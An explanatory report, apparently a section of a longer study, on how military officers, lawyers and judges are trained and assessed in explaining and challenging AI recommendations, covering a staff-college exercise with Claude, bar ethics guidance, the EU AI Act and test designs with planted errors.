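The Marine War College is trying out AI for intelligence support, developing courses of action (possible plans) and predicting outcomes in wargames. Instructors supervise every output, according to *AI Enters the Classroom at the Marine War College* (2025). This protects the exercise from bad advice, but students have less reason to doubt an output their instructor has already looked at.

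### Specialists, military lawyers and allies

The army also created a career field for AI officers, 49B, in December 2025. Its members get graduate-level training and learn to build, deploy and maintain AI systems. They could explain to a targeting officer how a classifier works and run tests on it. The targeting officer would still have to brief the commander, because he knows the target.

Military lawyers need to know how to question an AI recommendation more than how to produce one. Additional Protocol I requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders, but there is little public detail on what military lawyers' schools teach about AI. American military lawyers must also hold a licence from a state or other US jurisdiction, so the civilian bar's rules on competence, described below, apply to them too. Those rules mostly cover drafting and research, and a lawyer would not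 learn from them to ask, for example, when someone last checked the database entry for a building.

Allied officers get some of this teaching by attending American courses. The wargame included four international students, the planners' module included a British intelligence officer, and a Zambian lieutenant colonel in the elective built a tool for looking up doctrine. Britain's policy on understanding AI outputs would be a good starting point for a course, but the Ministry of Defence publishes far less about how it teaches this.

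French and NATO material is mostly about what training could become. Delaporte (2026), in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, describes large French exercises such as ORION, which test whether forces can keep themselves supplied under attack. She suggests that a conversational AI could help staff explore how their plans affect supply. She also expects that questioning an AI will make officers better at explaining their reasoning and challenging recommendations. This is plausible, but she offers no evidence for it, and practising only with an AI does not expose officers to pressure from an impatient superior.

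### One exercise, step by step

Noll and McConnell (2026), in *Designing AI Integration*, describe an exercise at the staff college in which students disputed an AI's analysis at length. Noll was one of the students, and McConnell teaches there. The group had no intelligence officer, so it got permission to use the ordinary commercial version of Claude, with unclassified material, to help work out which of five plans an imaginary enemy was following.

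1. The students wrote instructions. Claude had to cite the scenario's documents, and to stop and ask whenever information was missing or contradictory.
2. The exercise released 40 reports, one after another, and the students gave Claude each one word for word. It wrote back how the report fitted with the earlier ones and which enemy plan it supported. About every ten reports it updated a spreadsheet, which the students discussed.
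3. After the last report, Claude gave a 60 to 65 per cent chance that the enemy would go around the defenders at a place called Lop Buri, and a 30 to 35 per cent chance of an attack at Tak Fa. The main body of an enemy brigade was moving towards Lop Buri. But the enemy had put heavy bridging equipment on the route to Tak Fa, which would be odd if it meant only to pin the defenders down there.
4. The students challenged this. Claude had noticed the bridging equipment, but they thought it should count for more. They could have changed its weight at once. They chose to let Claude carry on with its own assessment, so that later reports could show who was right.

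In the scenario, the staff also had to brief the commander informally three days later. Noll and McConnell do not describe that briefing, so the rest of this example is invented. A student might begin like this.

> We think the enemy will go around us at Lop Buri, but we're less sure of it than Claude is. Claude gives Tak Fa about a one in three chance, but it wrote that estimate itself, and nobody has counted how often such estimates come true. We'd put Tak Fa close to even, because of the bridging equipment. We gave Claude the reports five more times without the ones about the brigade, and it chose Tak Fa each time, so its answer depends heavily on where that brigade is going.

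The commander asks how old the sighting of the brigade is. The student says it is eleven hours old and came from radar, which shows vehicles moving but not what they are. She asks whether the enemy could be driving lorries around to fool the radar, and he says he doesn't know. Then she asks what he would expect to see by midnight if he were wrong. He answers that the column would turn west at a certain junction, which a drone can watch. Telling her that Claude had weighed all forty reports would not have helped with any of these questions.

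Because the students disagree with Claude, his hardest task is to keep their reasons separate from Claude's. Claude based its answer on the brigade's movement, and the students doubt that answer because of the bridging equipment. If he mixed them up, she might think that Claude shared the doubts or that the students had no view of their own.

Noll and McConnell conclude that this exchange gave the students a deeper understanding of the situation. They had no comparison group working without AI. They also do not say which plan the enemy was following, so readers can't tell whether Claude or the students judged the bridges better.

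### What lawyers must know

American lawyers owe their clients competent work. In July 2024, the American Bar Association, whose model rules most states follow, applied this duty to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, lawyers must reasonably understand what the particular tool they use can and can't do, or get help from someone who does, but they need not become experts. How much of the tool's output they must check depends on the tool and the task. Managers at law firms should make sure their staff are trained. The opinion is advisory, but state bodies have taken similar positions, including the Texas ethics committee in February 2025.

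Under the opinion's passage on communication with clients, a lawyer must also tell her client about the AI if its output will influence a significant decision in the case, for instance if she used it to predict how a lawsuit will end. If she asked a model whether to settle, she must tell her client that she did, and the ordinary rules require her to explain the matter well enough for him to make an informed decision. Neither duty clearly requires her to find out what influenced the model's answer, so she could comply by telling him that she used AI and then giving her own reasons for settling.

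Few states specify how many hours of this training a lawyer needs. Florida has long required three hours of technology courses every three years, but a lawyer could spend all of them on cybersecurity. In a small American Bar Association survey in early 2024, 55 per cent of the 29 law schools that replied offered classes on AI. In 2025, Case Western Reserve University made a certificate in legal AI compulsory for its first-year law students.

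Law schools already have a good exercise for practising explanation in the moot, where students argue an invented appeal before a panel of judges who interrupt them. Suppose a student builds her argument on an AI memo that cites five cases, and a judge asks why the third still matters when a later one narrowed it. She will have no answer if she hasn't read the case, and the judge doesn't care how the software found it. Her supervisor would ask about the software before the hearing, including which database the tool searched, when the database was last updated, and what she asked the tool. A school could easily add that conversation to the moot, with a teacher as the supervisor.

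### What judges are offered

Judges have had less training. In a UNESCO survey published in 2024, 44 per cent of the judges, prosecutors and other court staff who replied had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. UNESCO runs a free online course on AI and the rule of law and has published a toolkit for judicial trainers. Its guidelines for courts list explainability and informed use among their principles.

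Guidance for judges in England and Wales explains how chatbots work, warns about invented cases and makes judges personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. It also says they generally don't have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. This is reasonable when a judge has a chatbot summarise a long document and then reads the original. It would be a poor rule for a risk score, because defendants can't respond to a score if nobody tells them it played a part in the decision.

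Written guidance alone may not change much. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two cases in which lawyers had relied on authorities that did not exist. The profession already had plenty of guidance on AI, but the court held that this was not enough and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure people followed it.

### Article 4 after the amendment

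European employers have a legal duty to teach their staff about AI, but it became weaker in July 2026. Article 4 of the AI Act used to require organisations that build or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with encouragement from governments. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the duty survived in a reduced form. Under the new text, quoted by the company blog 9am, organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

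The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition doesn't include explaining an output to somebody else, so a court that gives its judges an hour's lecture has probably complied, even if none of them could explain a risk score afterwards.

From December 2027, Article 26 will impose a stricter duty for high-risk systems, such as tools that help judges apply the law. Organisations will have to assign oversight of these systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article covers military systems.

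### How much technical knowledge a user needs

Lt. Col. Timothy Williams opens the staff college's elective by asking how many students know how their rifle works. Soldiers learn to strip a rifle so that they know what to do when it jams, and Williams argues that "AI is just another weapon system". His students learn how developers build and train language models, and how the models take in text. Two other instructors at the college, Edward Olson and John Yanikov, argue in *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that officers must understand the design of their tools well enough to notice when the output drifts or includes made-up information.

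The comparison with a rifle is only partly right. A soldier can usually find out why a rifle jammed by stripping it, but knowing how a language model splits text into fragments doesn't help an officer find out why it chose Lop Buri. He would learn more by removing a report from the input and running the model again, which requires no programming.

But it does help to know how a tool tends to fail. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) draws on wargames at the Army War College in which language models were weak at calculation, geography and long-term memory. The builders of the staff college's wargame knew about such weaknesses, so they gave their model a numbered map grid and tables for working out missile hits. Col. Ryan Bell, who commands an air assault brigade, however, says in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026)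 that language models don't really understand three-dimensional space and so are no good for developing courses of action. An officer who knows about this weakness will check distances and routes first.

The standard in Opinion 512, an understanding of what a tool can and can't do, seems about right for most users. The content of the training should depend on the job. A judge who hears bail cases would get more from an hour on base rates than from a week on neural networks, because her tool probably just adds up points. A targeting officer should know how to test an image model by covering part of the picture, and whom to call when the result makes no sense. Both settings also need someone with deeper knowledge, and the 49B officers could supply it if there were enough of them.

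Very short courses carry their own risk. Kahn and colleagues note that people who know a little about AI may be more prone to automation bias than people who know a lot. Forty-five minutes of online training may make some Marines more confident without making them better at spotting a mistake.

### Whether practice with AI weakens judgment

To question a recommendation, officers have to know what a good plan looks like, and they learn that by making plans. If software makes the plans from their first year on, they may never learn it. In *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, Delaporte (2026) draws a comparison with satellite navigation, which armies adopted while still teaching map and compass. She argues that forces should likewise train both with and without AI, partly because an enemy will attack the networks and power supplies it depends on.

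Students seem to lean on AI where they know least. War on the Rocks reports that students at the Marine Corps' staff college were more likely to use an AI planning tool outside their own field. An artillery officer was much keener on it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. His choice makes sense, since the tool had more information about supply than he did, but he was also poorly equipped to notice its mistakes. Noll's group likewise turned to Claude because the group had no intelligence officer.

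The best evidence of lost skill comes from other fields. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one growth in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before they started using AI. Other things may have changed over those months, which may explain part of the fall. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. Those who used the chatbot did 48 per cent better than other students in practice but 17 per cent worse in an exam without it.

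Bastani and colleagues also tested a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. Students who used it did far better during practice and about as well as everyone else in the exam. So the harm seems to come from getting finished answers, and teachers can avoid most of it by how they set up the exercise.

The builders of the wargame believe that AI sharpened their students' judgment. The officers repeatedly overruled the model, completed nine turns while groups without AI completed one or two, and identified 40 per cent more risks and alternative lines of play. In the sixth turn the model flagged a fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed. Like the Turkish students' practice results, all this shows how well the officers did with AI available. Nobody tested them without it afterwards to see what they had learned, and the people who built the tool also reported the results.

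Olson and Yanikov want students to master the planning process before they speed it up with AI, because someone who has never made a plan cannot judge one. But their college introduces AI early in the same academic year, so many students will learn both at once.

Military history teaches officers to question an AI system's data better than any course on language models does. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that the Pentagon measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and only 2 per cent of American commanders later called the count an effective measure. An officer who has studied that war will ask who supplied the data behind an AI recommendation and what they stood to gain from it.

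### Too few people to teach and supervise

The Pentagon wants its staff to adopt AI faster than it is hiring people to guide them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, GAO recommended that the department's chief AI office, which also provides AI training to the rest of the department, address the staffing needs of its responsible AI work. Most posts in the office's responsible AI division were still empty in February. By April, Oliverio reports, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan. The council meant to resolve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division was busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

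West Point can still teach AI105, but very few people are left to write common guidance, which may be one reason each school is inventing its own course. The department has also struggled to work out who needs such a course. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the posts that require AI skills.

New requirements will put more strain on teachers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* that AI is becoming a compulsory part of training for all the Pentagon's cybersecurity jobs. That workforce numbers about 240,000 and is 24,000 people short. The staff college expects the number of students who leave with AI skills to nearly triple next year.

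Teaching students to explain takes a lot of instructors' time, because somebody has to listen to each student and ask awkward questions. If 390 officers, three times this year's number, each gave one 20-minute briefing, their instructors would spend 130 hours listening. Software might do some of this work. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a staff college exercise in which a language model played the headquarters above the students' own. A model could similarly play a sceptical commander, giving every student a first round of questions at any hour. An instructor should still hear the last round, since a language model may fail to catch an explanation that is fluent but false.

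## How the ability to explain is assessed

A valid test must distinguish four abilities: knowing about AI, understanding a particular system, explaining one of its recommendations, and using that recommendation to decide well. A pretrial officer may know how neural networks learn but not what raises a score on his county's tool. He may understand the tool but explain a defendant's score badly because he never checked which missed court dates it counted. Or he may explain the score well but still recommend jail when the jail's log shows that one of those dates is wrong.

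### Quizzes and self-ratings

Most multiple-choice tests measure only what people know about AI. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) studied a robotics course for the US Navy that included training in using AI. Trainees did better on short quizzes after each unit, but their scores on a general AI literacy test did not rise significantly. When asked for the worst problem with black-box AI, many trainees answered that people may trust its decisions without question, and were marked wrong. The researchers later found that answer plausible and dropped the question.

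Multiple-choice questions about realistic problems were more successful, such as how vague engineers' reports affect a model that predicts landing-gear failures. Scores on these questions correlated at 0.61 with how well people trained an image classifier, compared with 0.43 for the general test. For a task in which people explained their choices in writing, the article's table gives 0.70 for the realistic questions and 0.24 for the general test, but the general test is described in the text as the better predictor. Only ten people completed every measure, so all these figures are rough. Realistic questions seem better than definitions, but picking the best of four answers is still much easier than producing an answer for a commander under time pressure.

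Self-ratings may not measure any of the four abilities. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test scores, and found a correlation of only 0.055. All three studies came from one research programme, so the true figure could be somewhat different, but they give a school no reason to use a questionnaire instead of a test. People also misjudge how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to use it for 33 per cent of a set of tasks but used it for 47 per cent.

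### Predicting what the system will do

An examiner can test whether someone understands a system by changing an input, for instance by hiding the lorry's lifting arm, and asking them to predict the output. The examiner then runs the model to check the prediction.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a careful version of this test. People study examples of a model's outputs and predict its output for new cases. They then see explanations and predict the outputs for the same cases again, so that any improvement comes from the explanations. In another version, they predict the model's output for an altered copy of a case they have already seen. The researchers balanced the alterations so that always answering "no change" would not earn a good score.

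A trainee who knows the subject but not the system can also do well. An officer who recognises launchers will predict most of a good model's labels correctly, because the model is usually right. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) deals with this by asking for estimates of both the true answer and the AI's answer. An examiner should include several cases in which the AI is wrong.

Results on this kind of test vary widely. In *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), people using one explanation method correctly predicted outputs 84 per cent of the time and the effect of a change 75 per cent of the time. But in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people did little better than guessing, with or without explanations, even for simple models that only add up weights for words.

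Explanations can raise users' confidence much more than their understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. When they also saw GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

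*Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that correct predictions don't show that somebody understood an explanation. The trainee may simply have noticed a pattern in the outputs, so the examiner has to listen to him explain an output to find out whether he can.

### Teaching it back and answering questions

In a teach-back, the trainee explains the recommendation in his own words to an examiner who knows how the system produced it. The examiner notes what he leaves out or gets wrong and asks him to explain those parts again. Doctors use the same technique to check that patients have understood their instructions.

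Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) show in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* how explaining affects people's confidence. Their participants used SHAP explanations to learn how a program predicted which borrowers would default, then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. Next, they wrote an account of how the program worked, predicted its output in eight cases, and saw their results.

| | 40 people with a moderator | 107 people working alone online |
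|---|---|---|
| Self-rating after studying the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Correct predictions out of 8 (guessing gives 1.86) | 2.85 | 2.66 |

Writing the account lowered people's ratings significantly only when a moderator was present. The moderated group also spent longer on it, so the extra effort may explain the difference. Taking the prediction test did not lower ratings in either group, but seeing the results did. Trainees should therefore be told which answers they got wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether people who write good accounts also give good explanations at work.

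An oral briefing adds time pressure and questions the trainee can't prepare for. The examiner plays the commander or judge, interrupts, and asks how old a picture is or what would change the trainee's mind. None of the 20 instruments Verí compares is an oral examination, so the main argument for using one is that it closely resembles the job.

### Comparing confidence with results

An examiner can ask the trainee how sure he is of each answer. If he says "90 per cent" for 20 answers and gets 14 (70 per cent) right, he is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The examiner should also check whether he is surer of his right answers than of his wrong ones. If a trainee always says "70 per cent" and is right 70 per cent of the time, his confidence is accurate on average, but a commander can't use it to decide which answers to doubt.

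People who use AI often overrate their results. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 law school admission questions with ChatGPT's help. On average they got 13 right and thought they had got 16.5. Those who reported knowing more about AI judged their scores less accurately. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which describes the published version with about 500 participants, also reports that greater AI literacy brings more overconfidence. But in the 2024 version participants rated their own AI literacy, so the result may show only that confident people rate both their knowledge of AI and their scores highly.

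People don't always overrate themselves. The 704 participants in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) underestimated their scores on a six-question test by about half a question to one question on average.

Presentation can change how well people think they understand a system. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, asked 200 people to predict how a program would classify the mood of short sentences. How predictable people found the program barely correlated with how well they predicted it (0.05), although an analysis that allowed for trust and other factors found a modest link. Heat maps made the program seem more predictable than bar charts of the same information did, but people predicted no better with them. When the researchers made the program partly random, predictions got worse and people did not notice.

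*Better Together?* (2024) cites research in which detailed explanations improved people's understanding but made them rate their own understanding lower. A school that judges its course by a confidence survey could therefore drop lessons that work.

### Forty recommendations, ten of them wrong

An examiner can test a trainee's decisions by mixing wrong recommendations with correct ones and seeing which the trainee accepts. For example, two trainees might each review 40 recommendations, 30 correct and 10 wrong.

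| | Trainee A | Trainee B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 28 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Right decisions overall | 32 of 40 (80%) | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |
| Share of errors accepted | 60% | 10% |
| Share of correct recommendations rejected | 7% | 20% |

The trainees' overall accuracy is almost the same, but A accepts six times as many wrong recommendations. Someone who accepted every recommendation would get 30 of the 40 right, and A does barely better than that. Which trainee is worse depends on what the software was recommending.

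| All 40 recommendations are to | Trainee A's mistakes | Trainee B's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Strike a target | 6 wrongful strikes, 2 real targets missed | 1 wrongful strike, 6 real targets missed |
| Spare a building because it is a school | 2 schools struck, 6 real targets missed | 6 schools struck, 1 real target missed |
| Detain a defendant | 6 people jailed wrongly, 2 released wrongly | 1 jailed wrongly, 6 released wrongly |
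| Release a defendant | 2 people jailed wrongly, 6 released wrongly | 6 jailed wrongly, 1 released wrongly |

When the software proposes strikes, A is worse for anyone who thinks a wrongful strike is at least as bad as a missed target. A and B are equally bad only if a wrongful strike is 0.8 times as bad as a missed target. The six launchers B misses could still kill people on the user's own side. When the software warns that buildings are schools, B is more dangerous.

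In bail cases where the tool recommends detention, A is worse if wrongful jailing matters at least as much as wrongful release. Where the tool recommends release, B is worse for anyone who thinks wrongful jailing is more than 1.25 times as bad as wrongful release. A court should therefore test its staff on both kinds of recommendation and report the results separately. The planted errors should be mistakes in the data, such as missed court dates that belong to someone else, because nobody can know in advance who will turn up for a hearing.

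Ten errors are too few to make fine distinctions between trainees. A trainee who accepts 30 per cent of errors in the long run would accept at most one of the ten in about one test in seven, and so might look as careful as B. The examiner should also ask for a reason for each rejection, since a trainee who rejected everything would catch all ten errors without understanding any of them.

### An illustrative marking scheme

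An examiner could mark a briefing by the five questions a user should be able to answer. The scheme below is an untested illustration.

| Question | 0 marks | 1 mark | 2 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system recommend, and over which alternatives? | Missing or wrong | The output alone | The output and the main alternatives |
| What information did it use, and how old was it? | Missing or wrong | Some sources or dates missing | Every important source, with its date |
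| What in this case moved the output? | Missing or false | An untested cause, described as untested, or "I don't know" | A cause the trainee has tested |
| How often are such outputs wrong in such cases? | Missing, or the system's own confidence score | A general accuracy figure | A count from similar cases |
| What did someone check independently, and why is acting warranted? | Neither | One of the two | Both |

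A trainee also fails, regardless of total score, for stating a false cause as fact or claiming that a check was done when it wasn't. Verí calls such rules non-compensatory because strength in one area can't make up for a serious failure in another.

Suppose a trainee gives this briefing about a defendant called Novak, whom an opaque risk tool has scored.

> The tool puts Ms Novak in the high band, for which the county recommends detention. The medium band would mean supervised release. It used her court record as of yesterday and her interview on Monday. Her two theft convictions pushed the score up. The tool is right about 70 per cent of the time. I rang her employer, who says she still has her job. The job gives her a good reason to stay in the county. I recommend supervised release.

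The examiner asks which band Novak would be in without the convictions, and the person being assessed says medium. She runs the tool without them, and the band is still high. When she changes Novak's three addresses in the past year to one, the band drops to medium.

The trainee gets two marks for the alternatives, two for the sources, none for the cause, one for the accuracy figure and two for the check and his reason. That makes 7 out of 10, but he fails because the cause he gave was false. His mistake could matter in court because, if Novak had moved to escape a violent partner, the judge would want to know that the moves had raised her score. If he had said that he didn't know the cause, he would have scored 8 and passed.

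Some research supports giving credit for admitting ignorance. *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (2023) counts knowing what information an explanation lacks as part of understanding it. But before a school used a scheme like this to decide careers, it would have to check that two examiners give the same briefing similar marks and find out how many capable trainees fail.

### Polished but false briefings

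A serious objection to oral examinations is that a confident speaker with a false explanation may score higher than a hesitant one with a true explanation. People do respond to fluent explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding AI-written text to visual explanations increased people's trust in the AI and how well they thought they understood it. Researchers often measure such impressions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 user studies and found that they most often measured users' experience, chiefly satisfaction and usefulness.

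An examiner can best avoid being misled by knowing the true cause of the model's recommendation before the briefing starts. She can use a practice model with a planted clue, such as a white stripe on launchers. A second examiner can mark a transcript without hearing the trainee. Both can mark clarity separately, since it still matters.

The examiner should also ask for the best reason to reject the recommendation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who had some familiarity with a problem but weren't sure they could solve it, much like an examiner hearing about an unfamiliar case. They did best, and accepted the fewest wrong answers, when they saw points for and against the AI's answer. Of the explanations tested, they did worst with a summary of the AI's reasoning.

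These precautions work less well for a large language model in real use, because the examiner, like the trainee, can't know everything that influenced the model's answer. She can mark the trainee only on what he tested and whether he was honest about the rest.

### Who examines this skill now

Some of the best-known training requirements, such as the Marine Corps' online course and Florida's technology hours for lawyers, record completion or hours. As published, they do not test whether people can explain a recommendation. Attendance is weak evidence of understanding, since *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) reports that even an accurate explainer video can lead people to overestimate what they have learned.

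Some courses come closer to testing the ability to explain. Officers in the staff college's elective brief their classmates on software they have built, and the Navy trainees had to give written reasons for their choices. Neither exercise certifies anyone to brief a commander on a real target. Armies and courts may also test the skill in unpublished exercises.

Existing examinations could test the ability to explain AI recommendations. The US military already certifies the people who work out exact target coordinates and those who estimate collateral damage, and it could add a briefing with a planted error to their certification. Candidates qualifying as solicitors in England and Wales interview a mock client and argue a case before an assessor who plays the judge. The assessor could give them an AI-written memo that cites a real case for a point it did not decide.

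Testing sitting judges is more delicate because a government could use poor marks as an excuse to remove judges it dislikes. A judicial college could instead run the planted-error exercise in private and give the results only to the judge who took it.
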